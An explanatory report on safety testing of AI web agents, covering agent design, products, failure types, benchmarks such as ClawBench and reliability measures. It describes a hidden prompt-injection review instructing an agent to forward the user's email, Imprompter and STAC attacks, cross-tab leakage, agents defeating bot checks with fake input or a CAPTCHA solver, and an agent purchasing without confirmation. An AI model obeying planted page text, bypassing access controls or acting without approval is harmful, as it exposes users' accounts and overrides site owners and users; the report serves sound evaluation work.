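# Safety standards and robustness benchmarks for web agents before widespread deployment

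## What web agents are and how they fail

A web agent is an AI system that reads and operates websites for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a train or comparing electricity tariffs, and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and, if the user allows it, buys things and sends messages. Several large technology companies now sell web agents to the public, mostly as part of a chat assistant or a browser. Because a web agent can spend money and disclose private information, a faulty one can do damage that a faulty search engine cannot.

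### The agent loop

A web agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and usually images) and produces text. The model cannot click anything on its own. A second piece of software, the harness, shows it pages, carries out its actions and limits what it may do. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", another name for the harness.

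A user might ask a web agent to book the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London this Friday that arrives before noon. The agent then works in a loop.

1. The harness opens the rail company's site and captures the page, as text, as a screenshot or as both. The text version is often a pared-down list of the page's headings, fields and buttons, each with a number.
2. The harness joins this capture to the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and sends the whole bundle to the model.
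3. The model replies with an action, for instance "type Leeds into field 4".
4. The harness checks the action against its limits and, if nothing forbids it, carries it out in the browser.
5. The site responds with a changed page, the harness captures that page, and the loop begins again.

A booking might take thirty turns. It ends when the model marks the task as done, the harness reaches its step limit, or the user takes over.

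Some web agents are designed to hand control back to the user at certain steps. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that pauses at each sign-in page so the user can type the password into a separate form. The form sends the password straight to the browser, so the model never receives it. OpenAI also designed the agent to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The separate form protects the password but does less to protect the account, because the signed-in session stays open for later tasks until it expires, and an agent in that session can do much of what the user could.

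### Whose browser the agent works in

A website recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser at sign-in. Which accounts an agent can reach therefore depends largely on which cookies it can use, and this varies widely between products.

A separate remote browser, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, starts with none of the user's cookies. It builds up its own as the user signs in to sites, and it has no access to the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. An agent in the user's own browser, by contrast, starts with access to every account that is open there. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes one such mode, Claude in Chrome, a browser add-on that lets the company's model, Claude, work on the page in front of the user. This is convenient for the train booking because the rail account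 is already open, but it is also more dangerous because a hostile page that gains control of the agent may also be able to reach the user's mailbox.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer an intermediate option, a browser built into their desktop apps that runs on the user's machine but keeps its own cookies. Importing cookies can weaken that separation. Anthropic's app offers to import them from the user's ordinary browser, with every site selected by default. That includes banking and email sites, although the app labels these and lists them first. On the help page that describes the import, Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. Anthropic blocks sites it considers high-risk, but a user who accepts the whole import list may still give the agent access to accounts that the company advises against using it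 for.

Claude does not always use the user's preferred browser. If that browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one, unless the user asked for a particular browser by name. Testing only one mode therefore leaves part of the product untested.

### The products in late 2026

Web agent products change so quickly that any list of them needs a date. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent inside it, in October 2025. Nine months later, Stan (2026) reported its closure in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. OpenAI now offers the cloud browser on most paid plans, the built-in browser in its desktop app, and an extension for the user's own Chrome. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*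 recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins.

Google has also shut Project Mariner, an experimental agent that worked from screenshots, and moved many of its features elsewhere, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Google's current agent is auto browse, a Chrome feature that runs on the Gemini model. In December 2026, Google opened it to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal's *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026). A Google vice-president had used it to complete a school-lottery form of more than ten pages. McNeal calls the feature "cloud-based", which doesn't make clear whose cookies it uses, so a buyer would have to ask.

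Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works in a hidden tab of the Edge browser, using the user's own sign-ins. When Nopanen (2026) tried it in August for *Copilot Cowork browser use*, it was off by default and an administrator had to enable it. By November, Microsoft had made the Edge version generally available to Microsoft 365 Copilot licence holders, according to 快科技's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), a Chinese news report. Companies can also build their own web agents. In *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA*, Muralidharan (2026) announced the general release of a developer tool that provides managed browsers, a live view and a way for a person to take control.

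Comet, a browser with an agent from the search company Perplexity, still appears to be available, though on changed terms. In September, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that control of the browser now required credits. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported in late November on a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. Amazon won a temporary order to stop the agent from shopping in its store, but an appeals court lifted it, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The case continues.

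A product can easily be discontinued while its test results are still in use. Atlas, for example, lasted about ten months. Test results are therefore more useful if they list the model, harness version, browser mode and date as well as the product's name.

### Five kinds of failure

The train booking can go wrong in at least five ways, and each calls for its own kind of test.

| Kind of failure | Example |
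|---|---|
| Error with no attacker | The agent books the right train for the wrong Friday. |
| Breaking a rule while finishing the task | The agent buys the right ticket without the approval that the user's employer requires. |
| Obeying a harmful user | A user tells the agent to buy tickets with stolen card numbers, and it does. |
| Hijacking or deception by a page | Hidden text in a traveller's review leads the agent to send the user's emails to a stranger. |
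| Leakage between websites through the browser | A page in one tab obtains, by way of the agent, the contents of the user's webmail in another. |

A test that checks only the final booking will catch the wrong Friday but miss the skipped approval, because an agent can skip approval and still book the correct ticket. With a harmful user, the scoring is reversed, and the agent fails if it completes the task. These differences are a good reason to distrust any single "safety score" that averages across the rows of the table. CAISI likewise separates attacks on agents from harm done by an uncompromised model, such as one that meets a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose.

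Hijacking, which has no close counterpart in human error, happens when a prompt injection leads an agent to carry out an attacker's task. A prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that the agent wrongly takes as an instruction. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the way developers build agents. The harness generally has to combine the developer's trusted instructions and whatever the agent is reading into a single input. Older software that used databases had a similar weakness, because an attacker could type a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no equally firm separation, so it must work out from the wording and context which sentences to obey.

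In the train example, the attacker posts a review on the rail site, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest messages before paying. The harness captures the page as text, including the invisible letters, and passes it to the model along with the user's request. If the model then chooses to open the mailbox, and the harness allows that site, the attack has begun. An agent that worked only from screenshots would probably miss the white letters, but attackers have other methods. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, cites work in which pop-up windows steered agents towards unsafe clicks.

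A page can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. If a counterfeit rail site looks genuine, the agent will enter the passenger's details while following the user's request exactly. OpenAI's cloud browser uses a second model to check sign-in requests for this kind of fraud.

The companies do not present their defences as complete. Google has added protections against prompt injection to auto browse on Android, along with confirmation before certain sensitive actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Anthropic says its safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but cannot remove it, and OpenAI makes a similar admission. The practical question for testers is therefore how often attacks succeed and how much damage the successful ones do.

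Leakage depends on the browser as much as the model. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or controlling another. An agent that can read several tabs and type into any of them can carry information across that boundary. *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, summarises a full demonstration of such an attack on Atlas. The leak may well begin with a prompt injection, which a better model might ignore. It still has its own row in the table because a better-designed browser would keep the data from crossing even if the model followed the hostile text.

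### Why safety in chat does not carry over

Developers commonly test a chat model by sending it prompts, some of them harmful, and grading the replies. The results are some evidence of how the model would behave as an agent, since a model that refuses to explain card fraud may well refuse to commit it through a browser. But the evidence is weak because of how the agent's loop works.

An agent can take unsafe actions even when its text looks safe. Deng and colleagues describe Imprompter, an attack in which agents issued unsafe commands to their tools while their text still appeared well behaved. A grader who read only the final message, such as "Your ticket is booked", would miss the problem. Their survey also describes STAC, an attack that chains together tool actions that look harmless individually but do harm in combination. For example, an agent might read a mailbox and then copy its contents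 into a web form. These attacks show that such failures are possible, but not how often a model that passes safety tests in chat will fail as an agent. Measuring that would require testing the same model in both settings.

Web agents also read different input from chat models. In a plain chat, the user writes nearly everything the model reads apart from the developer's instructions. On the web, most of the input comes from strangers, some of whom have reason to attack. A model can reliably refuse bad requests from users and still have had little exposure to bad requests placed inside a hotel description.

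Agents are also more likely to fail on longer tasks. If an agent chose correctly at 99 of every 100 steps and could never repair a mistake, it would complete a thirty-step booking without error only 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why an error rate that hardly matters in a single reply can matter a great deal in a multi-step purchase.

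The harness also affects how safe an agent is. Anthropic's harness compares each action with the user's request, and OpenAI's asks for confirmation before a payment. A chat test exercises neither check, so an agent may be safer than its model. But a harness that allows every site and never asks for confirmation could make an otherwise safe model dangerous. Tests should therefore cover the model, harness and browser together. Deng and colleagues argue that robustness tests should include interactive web tasks and records of many steps, as well as single prompts.

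### Benchmarks, guidelines, standards, certification and law

People who discuss agent safety often use these words interchangeably, and a committee that confuses them is likely to use one instrument where it needs another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an environment to run them in and a rule for scoring the results. For example, AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings, including a bank and a travel service, and measures whether planted text can hijack an agent. Benchmarks make it possible to compare agents, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough, and a company can choose not to run them. Like other software, benchmarks can also have bugs, and CAISI's staff had to fix some in AgentDojo's attack scenarios while using it.

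A guideline is published advice that a public body or an industry group can write fairly quickly. It can cover matters that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as how clearly an agent should explain a request for permission. Its weakness is that it is not binding, so two companies can both say they follow it and do quite different things. In its 2026 document, CAISI asks for information that may be used in writing guidelines, and the document imposes no duty on anyone.

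A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body adopts through an agreed procedure, usually after negotiation among companies, experts and governments. A standard for web agents could specify the benchmark, the number of runs, the attacks and the pass mark precisely enough for an outsider to check. Most standards are voluntary until a contract or law refers to them. They also take time to agree, so a list of attacks that was current when drafting began may be out of date by publication.

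Certification is a formal statement, preferably from an independent body, that a particular thing meets a particular standard. It saves each buyer from having to repeat the tests, but it cannot be better than the standard behind it, and the buyer has to read what it covers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for example, covers how an organisation manages information security. It does not directly cover whether the organisation's web agent resists a hostile page. A certificate for an agent also applies to only one version, and the supplier may replace the model next month.

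A legal requirement is a duty that a state can enforce. Only such a requirement can force an unwilling company to test its product, or keep the product off the market. But requiring a measurement by law does not make the measurement sound. A law might require certification to a standard that is based on a benchmark. If that benchmark counts the unapproved train ticket as a success, the agent will be certified and will meet the legal requirement too.

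## Choosing where to test: recorded pages, copied sites or live sites

A benchmark designer can test an agent on the train booking in four ways. They can show the agent pages saved while a person made the booking, run a working booking site on their own servers, build an imitation of the real company's site, or send the agent to the real site. The choice affects which failures the test can reveal, whether another lab can repeat it, and who is harmed when the agent makes a mistake.

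| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Real pages, but nothing responds to the agent | Exact | Almost none |
| Self-hosted sites | Working sites without a real company behind them | High | Almost none |
| Replicas of real sites | Familiar layouts with simpler machinery underneath | High | Almost none |
| Live sites | Complete | Low, and worse as time passes | Real orders, messages, accounts and traffic |

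### Recorded pages

Mind2Web (2023) is the standard example of a benchmark built on recorded pages. It has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, according to *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent receives a saved page and proposes the next action, which the scorer compares with what a human did at the same point.

Testing on recorded pages is cheap, and any lab can repeat it exactly. But there are usually several good ways to complete a task on a website, and the scorer accepts only the one in the recording. If the person recorded picked Friday from a calendar, an agent that types the date loses points, although both would have worked. The bigger problem for safety is that the agent's actions have no effect, so the test can't show whether it would buy the wrong ticket, or notice the mistake and cancel. Developers can still use recordings to check that a model finds the right button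 after each change, but the results are no basis for deciding to release it.

### Self-hosted sites and replicas

*WebArena* (2023) describes an early set of working websites that researchers could host themselves. Its designers used the open-source software behind many real sites and filled it with data from real ones. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map, and write the route into a file in a code repository. The designers avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated visitors) would stop some agents, and because sites change without warning, so agents tested months apart would not face the same test.

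*WebChoreArena* (2025) reused these sites for tedious jobs, such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages. These jobs are particularly hard to score on a live shopping site because product listings and review counts keep changing.

An agent's score can vary between runs even if the site behaves identically, because a model's output is partly random and the company serving the model may change something. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents ten purpose-built websites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed starting state, so that the same actions always have the same results. A tester still needs several runs even on copied sites like these, but can attribute any differences to the agent rather than the site.

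Replicas go further and imitate particular companies' sites. The benchmark REAL has replicas of 11 popular sites and 112 everyday tasks, according to *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025). The replicas include Omnizon (Amazon), Udriver (Uber) and NetworkIn (LinkedIn), according to *WAREX* (2025), a study of agent reliability. A program can inspect the site's final state for tasks that change something, while a model grades answers to questions against a rubric. However, *WAREX* used REAL's model-based grader for all 112 tasks because the researchers considered it more accurate than the hard-coded check. Controlling the site makes correct scoring easier, but someone still has to write a check that works.

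By late 2025 the best reported score on REAL for a leading model with a simple harness was about 41 per cent, but that figure is too old to indicate how hard the benchmark is now. The title of the REAL paper refers to "deterministic simulations", so Zhang and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing REAL as a live-site benchmark with manual scoring.

Copied sites have two large advantages for safety testing. The agent can complete a purchase, and the tester can then inspect the order and reset the site. The tester can also change any page, for instance by adding a hostile review. But a copy contains only the obstacles its builders thought of. A real rail company may demand a code sent by text message, reject a foreign card, sell the last seat while the agent is reading, or show half its visitors a different layout.

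### Live sites for reading and comparing

Most early live benchmarks had the agent look something up. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and agents work on the current pages rather than saved copies, according to Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*. Princeton has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard for this benchmark and is focusing on measuring reliability instead. Some published Online-Mind2Web scores are disputed.

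*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is a much longer test of this kind, with 200 tasks that each span several live sites. The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain to label their own Chrome browsing history, producing 2,380 episodes. Screening for accuracy, feasibility, login requirements and quality left 696. A language model then joined related episodes into longer tasks, and the researchers inspected the results.

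Only 90 of the 200 tasks came about this way. The researchers wrote 30 from their own queries, and a model generated the other 80 from examples, after which human reviewers filtered the results. The benchmark is therefore a less direct sample of real browsing than its description suggests. Still, the tasks look like things people want done, for example comparing the lease on a Tesla in Los Angeles with the cost of a trailer and a rented home.

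Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the experiment, met every requirement on 44.5 per cent of the tasks. Its average score on the individual requirements was 68.9 per cent. It often finished most of a long task but missed part of it, which a single pass-or-fail score would not show.

Live tasks also go out of date. One Odysseys task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums with a real game at each, which is impossible after the season's last games. Another includes finding the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse over the coming week, so the right answer changes daily. Jang and colleagues mention one remedy, a 2025 benchmark called Navi-Bench that generates its questions and pass conditions from the current date and the current state of the sites. This keeps the tasks solvable, but two labs that test a month apart won't be using quite the same tasks.

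The tasks in Odysseys are mostly research, comparison and filling shopping carts, so they pose little danger but also provide little evidence on whether an agent can be trusted to make payments.

### How ClawBench stops the order at the last step

ClawBench, released in April 2026, was designed to test that final stage on real sites. It covers 144 live sites with 153 state-changing tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments, applying for jobs and posting reviews. Participants listed sites they used and proposed tasks for them. Annotators turned the proposals into precise instructions and did every task themselves. The median human run took about four and a half minutes.

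Zhang and colleagues call their technique final-request interception, and it depends on how browsers communicate with websites. When a user clicks a button, the browser typically sends the site an HTTP request, a message with an address, a method (usually GET to fetch something and POST to submit something) and often some data. Filling a basket and a form can produce hundreds of requests, but often only one of them places the order.

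1. A human completes the task and identifies the request that would commit it. The annotator records the pattern of its address, its method and the data it must contain.
2. The agent starts in a fresh browser without cookies. It has the details of a fictional customer, Alex Green, and a new disposable email address.
3. Software connected to the browser compares each outgoing request with the recorded pattern. Page loads, searches, sign-ins and form checks go through to the real site.
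4. When a request matches, the software saves it and blocks it before it reaches the site. It then stops the agent.
5. A judge model compares the saved request and the record of the run with the human's run, and decides whether the agent passed.

The public dataset, NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), includes the rule for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The rule blocks any POST request to the address that creates a job or the one that confirms a booking. The agent can therefore search for a worker and choose a time on the real site, but it cannot confirm the booking.

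Saving the request also improves the scoring, because the request contains exactly what the agent was about to order. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard page, an agent that enters the wrong delivery address will fail even if its request went to the right place. On the rail site, the saved request would show that the ticket was for the wrong Friday.

In the published validation, the software blocked every annotated request that the annotator reached in the human runs, and it never blocked ordinary navigation by mistake. For the agent runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 177,687 requests that the software had let through and that were of types that can change data on a server. Almost all were for advertising, tracking, security checks or fetching data. Words such as "checkout" or "payment" appeared in 464 of them, and a manual inspection of those found none that had caused an irreversible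 action.

The researchers acknowledge that they excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, so a journey that needs separate tickets from two rail companies would not qualify. They also excluded uncontrolled changes to account settings, compulsory phone codes and identity checks, and real payments with no safe point at which to intervene. They offer no guarantee beyond the one annotated request, and agents can stray from the intended site. In one run, an application to rent a flat through Zillow turned into a contact message on a different site, which a rule written for Zillow would not stop.

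The software's documentation shows a less obvious gap. For tasks that need a valid payment card, NAIL Group uses a placeholder rule that never matches anything, so the software blocks nothing and the session continues until it times out. The documentation's worked example, an Uber Eats order, has one of these placeholders, even though the accompanying text describes the software catching the order. Uber Eats is actually protected in that task because Alex Green's card does not work. The perfect validation result therefore covers less than it appears to, since a rule that matches nothing cannot be tested by seeing what it blocks.

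The agent runs support the same conclusion. Software captured and blocked a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the published success rates imply about 215 passes, so at least 104 passes must have had no captured request. The judge model based these passes on the rest of the record, for example because the agent had done everything up to a compulsory phone check. They may be fair, but the evidence for them is weaker than a captured request with the right contents.

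The blocking can also stop an agent too early. One agent was buying skin-care products and had typed half of a street address when the run ended. The shop's page had sent a background request with the address still blank, and that request matched the rule. The software stops the agent whenever a request matches, so it may well have ended this run itself, although Zhang and colleagues present the run as an example of an agent failing to commit to the last step. Anyone who reuses the method should test each rule with several agents as well as a human, because agents fill in forms in ways that trigger different background requests.

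### What the success rates measure

In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, with 33.3 per cent. Qwen 3.5 came second with 26.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5 per cent. Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not completed by any model. Sonnet had scored about twice as high on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, according to the news site Neurohive's *ClawBench*.

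Later results make it hard to attribute that difference to realism. The ClawBench team ran the same 153 tasks with another harness, Hermes, and published the scores in the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* reproduces. Separately, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, gave Sonnet written advice drawn from people's browsing. The table shows Sonnet's results.

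| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sites | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified | Self-hosted | 66.4% |
| WebArena-Hard, without advice | Self-hosted | 60.5% |
| WebArena-Hard, with advice | Self-hosted | 81.4% |
| ClawBench, OpenClaw harness (original result) | Live | 33.3% |
| ClawBench, Hermes harness | Live | 56.9% |
| ClawBench, with advice | Live | 68.4% |

With Hermes, Sonnet came within ten points of its WebArena-Verified score. The harness probably accounts for much of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it, because the sites may have changed between the two ClawBench experiments. GPT-5.4's score rose from 6.5 to 25.5 per cent with Hermes. In the original experiment, it had made a median of only four browser actions before stopping, which suggests that it worked badly with the OpenClaw harness. Zhang and colleagues warned that their scores apply to a model in a particular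 harness, so the 33.3 per cent is best understood as Sonnet's score in OpenClaw in spring 2026.

Jiang and colleagues removed answers from the advice given to Sonnet and kept only general procedures. They argue, fairly, that memorised page details would be useless on sites that keep changing. But Sonnet reached 68.4 per cent with a library of advice, and a buyer should not expect the same result from an agent without one.

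Their experiment does provide some evidence on repeatability. Without advice, Sonnet passed 32.9 per cent of 152 tasks, almost exactly the original figure. ClawBench also reports that repeated runs of one model agree to within two percentage points on a newer set of tasks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the example offered for others to reproduce is a model that passed only 3 of 129 tasks, and a score that low has little room to vary.

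The newer set has 130 tasks on 63 platforms. On it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.6 per cent when the judge model resolved doubtful cases in the agent's favour and 24.6 per cent when it did not. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4 and 18.5 per cent. By then, the highest score on the original tasks was 61.4 per cent, from Opus 4.6 with Hermes, although the introduction to Ecosyste.ms's copy still lists 33.3 per cent as the best. All these scores date from May 2026 or earlier, several model releases ago, so buyers cannot rely on them to predict what a current agent can do.

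Bot detection explains part of the low original scores, but there is little evidence on how much. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's 102 failures and found that a bot check had blocked the agent in 8. In 7 others the agent stopped just before the final submission, and in 5 it got stuck at login or sign-up. If the sample is typical, bot checks were involved in about 31 of the 102 failures. Without those checks, the agent would have scored about 54 per cent at most, since it might have made other mistakes on the same tasks. Sites can easily spot these agents because they press keys 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, compared with roughly 200 for a person, and never move the mouse. Hermes may have done better partly because it set off fewer checks, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

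Whether a blocked run counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that meets a bot check, stops and tells the user has behaved well from a safety standpoint, even though it has failed a buyer who wanted groceries delivered. A live benchmark should therefore separately report the share of runs that sites blocked.

### What live testing costs site owners

A single test run places little burden on a live site. Sonnet's runs on ClawBench involved a median of 710 requests, slightly fewer than the human runs. With eight models and roughly one task per site, each site received a handful of visits. But if the benchmark became a standard and a hundred developers each ran every task ten times before a release, each site would receive a thousand fictional customers.

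Testing agents on live sites causes problems besides traffic. Agents register accounts for fictional people, and those accounts may stay on the site. A payment attempt with a card that cannot work resembles card fraud. A seat in the agent's basket may be unavailable to a real traveller for several minutes. Tests also affect companies that the tester never meant to involve. In the ClawBench runs, 57 per cent of the data-changing requests that passed through went to tracking and advertising services, which therefore collected information about fictional shoppers.

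Many sites forbid automated access in their terms of service, and a bot check is a fairly clear refusal. The law on how far sites can enforce such refusals is unsettled, and Amazon and Perplexity are still in dispute over an agent that shops for its users. Perplexity can at least argue that it acts for real customers whom Amazon wants to serve. People running a benchmark have a weaker case for access because their agents will never buy anything.

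Zhang and colleagues tell other researchers to respect site policies and avoid heavy automated traffic, and they state that the benchmark is not meant for bypassing bot checks or terms of service. Yet under their scoring rules, an agent that meets a CAPTCHA must try to solve it and fails the task if it cannot. In the recorded runs, one agent sent Zillow's bot check a series of fake mouse and touch signals, and another spent its time on Overleaf, a document-editing site, writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA. Scoring agents this way gives developers a reason to build ones that defeat other people's access controls. It would be better to end the run at the bot check and record it as blocked.

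Testers can also ask site owners for permission. An owner who agrees can supply test accounts and agree to a limit on traffic, or provide a staging site, a private version where the company tries out changes before customers see them. A staging site runs the company's real code without involving customers. These tests are somewhat less realistic because the owner will probably switch off bot detection for the tester, and the companies that agree may have unusually orderly websites.

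### Why attack tests need a site the tester controls

To test hijacking on the live rail site, a tester would have to post the hostile review there, where other people's agents would also read it. Even a mild instruction, such as one to open a harmless page, would interfere with people who had not agreed to take part. Posting the review would very likely break the site's terms and, in some countries, perhaps computer misuse law.

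Final-request interception does not solve this problem, because the tester must know in advance which request to block. In an ordinary purchase, the human run reveals it. But a hijacked agent might send an email, upload a file, change a password, or hide stolen data in the URL of a normal-looking page request, and blocking everything that could do harm would stop the site from working. On a copied site with fake accounts and no connection to the outside, the tester can let the agent carry out the attacker's task and see how far it gets. Copies also allow a fair comparison, since the tester can run the same page with and without the hostile text, from the same starting point, as often as necessary.

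Testers who want real pages can fetch one from a live site and insert the hostile text in their own browser, so that nobody else sees it. The agent's next actions may still reach the live site, so this method is suitable mainly when the agent has no access to real accounts and the attacker's task leads to a separate page that the tester owns.

Live sites are better for testing reliability, because the most interesting failures are often ones that nobody would think to build into a copy. In the ClawBench runs, the insurance-comparison site Insurify rejected a Canadian postcode, and its date boxes ignored one method of entering text but accepted another. Qwen 3.5 got past both problems. On Doodle, a scheduling site, GPT-5.4 could not find a stable way to select times in the calendar and gave up after about a dozen attempts with code. On the same task, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an invalid command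 until it ran out of time. A benchmark designer who has seen such a failure can build it into a copied site and test later agents there without using the live site.

### A rule for combining settings

The sensible rule is to run each test in the most controlled setting where the target failure could still occur, then check a sample of the results on live sites. For a web agent approaching release, the rule applies as follows.

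- Recorded pages are for quick checks during development. They count for nothing in the release decision.
- Copied sites take all the attack tests, all the tasks with more than one irreversible step, and most of the repeated runs.
- Live sites take a limited number of ordinary tasks, with fictional data and light traffic, and with the owner's permission where the tester can get it. A task qualifies only if the tester can block or undo every irreversible step.

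Testers should run some tasks on both a replica and the original site, with the same wording and the same harness. If an agent books 90 out of 100 trains on the replica but 60 out of 100 on the real site, the replica is missing something important, and the tester should find out what before relying on its scores. The published comparison of 66.4 per cent on WebArena-Verified with 33.3 per cent on ClawBench cannot support that inference, because the tasks differed as well as the sites.

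## Measuring reliability when nobody is attacking

Suppose an agent makes 90 of 100 train bookings correctly. The score does not show how the other ten failed. Those travellers lost a few minutes if the agent stopped and reported that it could not finish, but they lost money if it bought the wrong tickets. The score also does not show whether the same ten tasks would fail again tomorrow. Users can work around an agent that always fails on bookings with a railcard, but not one that might fail on any booking.

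Operator, an earlier web agent from OpenAI, once bought something without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the purchase as one reason to measure reliability separately from average success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reaches the same position from an engineering perspective. It argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions, so an average score is at best part of the evidence.

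### Succeeding every time

The simplest measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If each run has a 90 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. At that rate, an agent that books a commuter's train every week has about a 57 per cent chance of getting at least one booking wrong in eight weeks.

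Developers often report a similar-looking figure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent and eight runs, it is above 99.99 per cent. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can try eight versions of some code and keep the one that works. It is misleading for tasks that change state, such as buying travel tickets, because the user cannot simply discard the wrong tickets bought in failed runs.

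To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use this formula, averaged over all tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent passes a task in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose 8 of those runs, and 9 of those choices leave out the failed run. The estimate for that task is therefore 9/45, or 20 per cent. One task gives a crude estimate, but the errors tend to cancel over many tasks.

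### When failures cluster

The figure of 43 per cent applies to an agent for which every task is equally difficult. The table compares three hypothetical agents that each succeed in 90 per cent of runs on 100 tasks.

| Agent | Pattern of success | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% |
| B | Always on 80 tasks, half the time on the other 20 | 90% | 80% |
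| C | Always on 90 tasks, never on the other 10 | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, clustering failures on particular tasks can only raise pass^k, so the lowest possible pass^k is the average raised to the power k. Agent C is the easiest to release safely, because the developer can find the ten bad tasks and block them. But pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task. A user who gives any of the three agents eight different tasks, chosen at random, has roughly a 43 per cent chance that all eight will succeed.

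Real agents fall between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2 per cent of runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and passed 61.2 per cent of tasks in all three attempts. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have passed only about 35 per cent of them all three times, so its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 passed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 per cent in all ten.

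Newer models show the same gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of runs but passed only 47.5 per cent of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent. The two models therefore differed by nine points on average success and thirty on repeated success. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 89 per cent of tasks at least once and 11 per cent every time. These agents used software tools rather than web pages, so the results show how far average and repeated success can diverge but do not predict either rate for a web agent.

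An agent's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks change. Repeated ClawBench runs had overall scores within two percentage points of each other, but agents may have passed different tasks each time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when tasks were repeated, gains and losses on individual tasks largely cancelled out in the average. Of the 24 tasks that one agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time.

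### Why an agent fails a task it has already done

An obvious possible cause of inconsistency between runs is the randomness in a model's output, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this setting on three small models, with further measures to make the computation itself repeatable. The share of tasks passed in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for one model but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for another. All three models still failed some tasks that they had passed before.

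Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the scoring program would check. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent, Claude's from 61.2 to 67.3 and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7 to 38.2. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from agents interpreting a vague request in different reasonable ways, only one of which earned the point.

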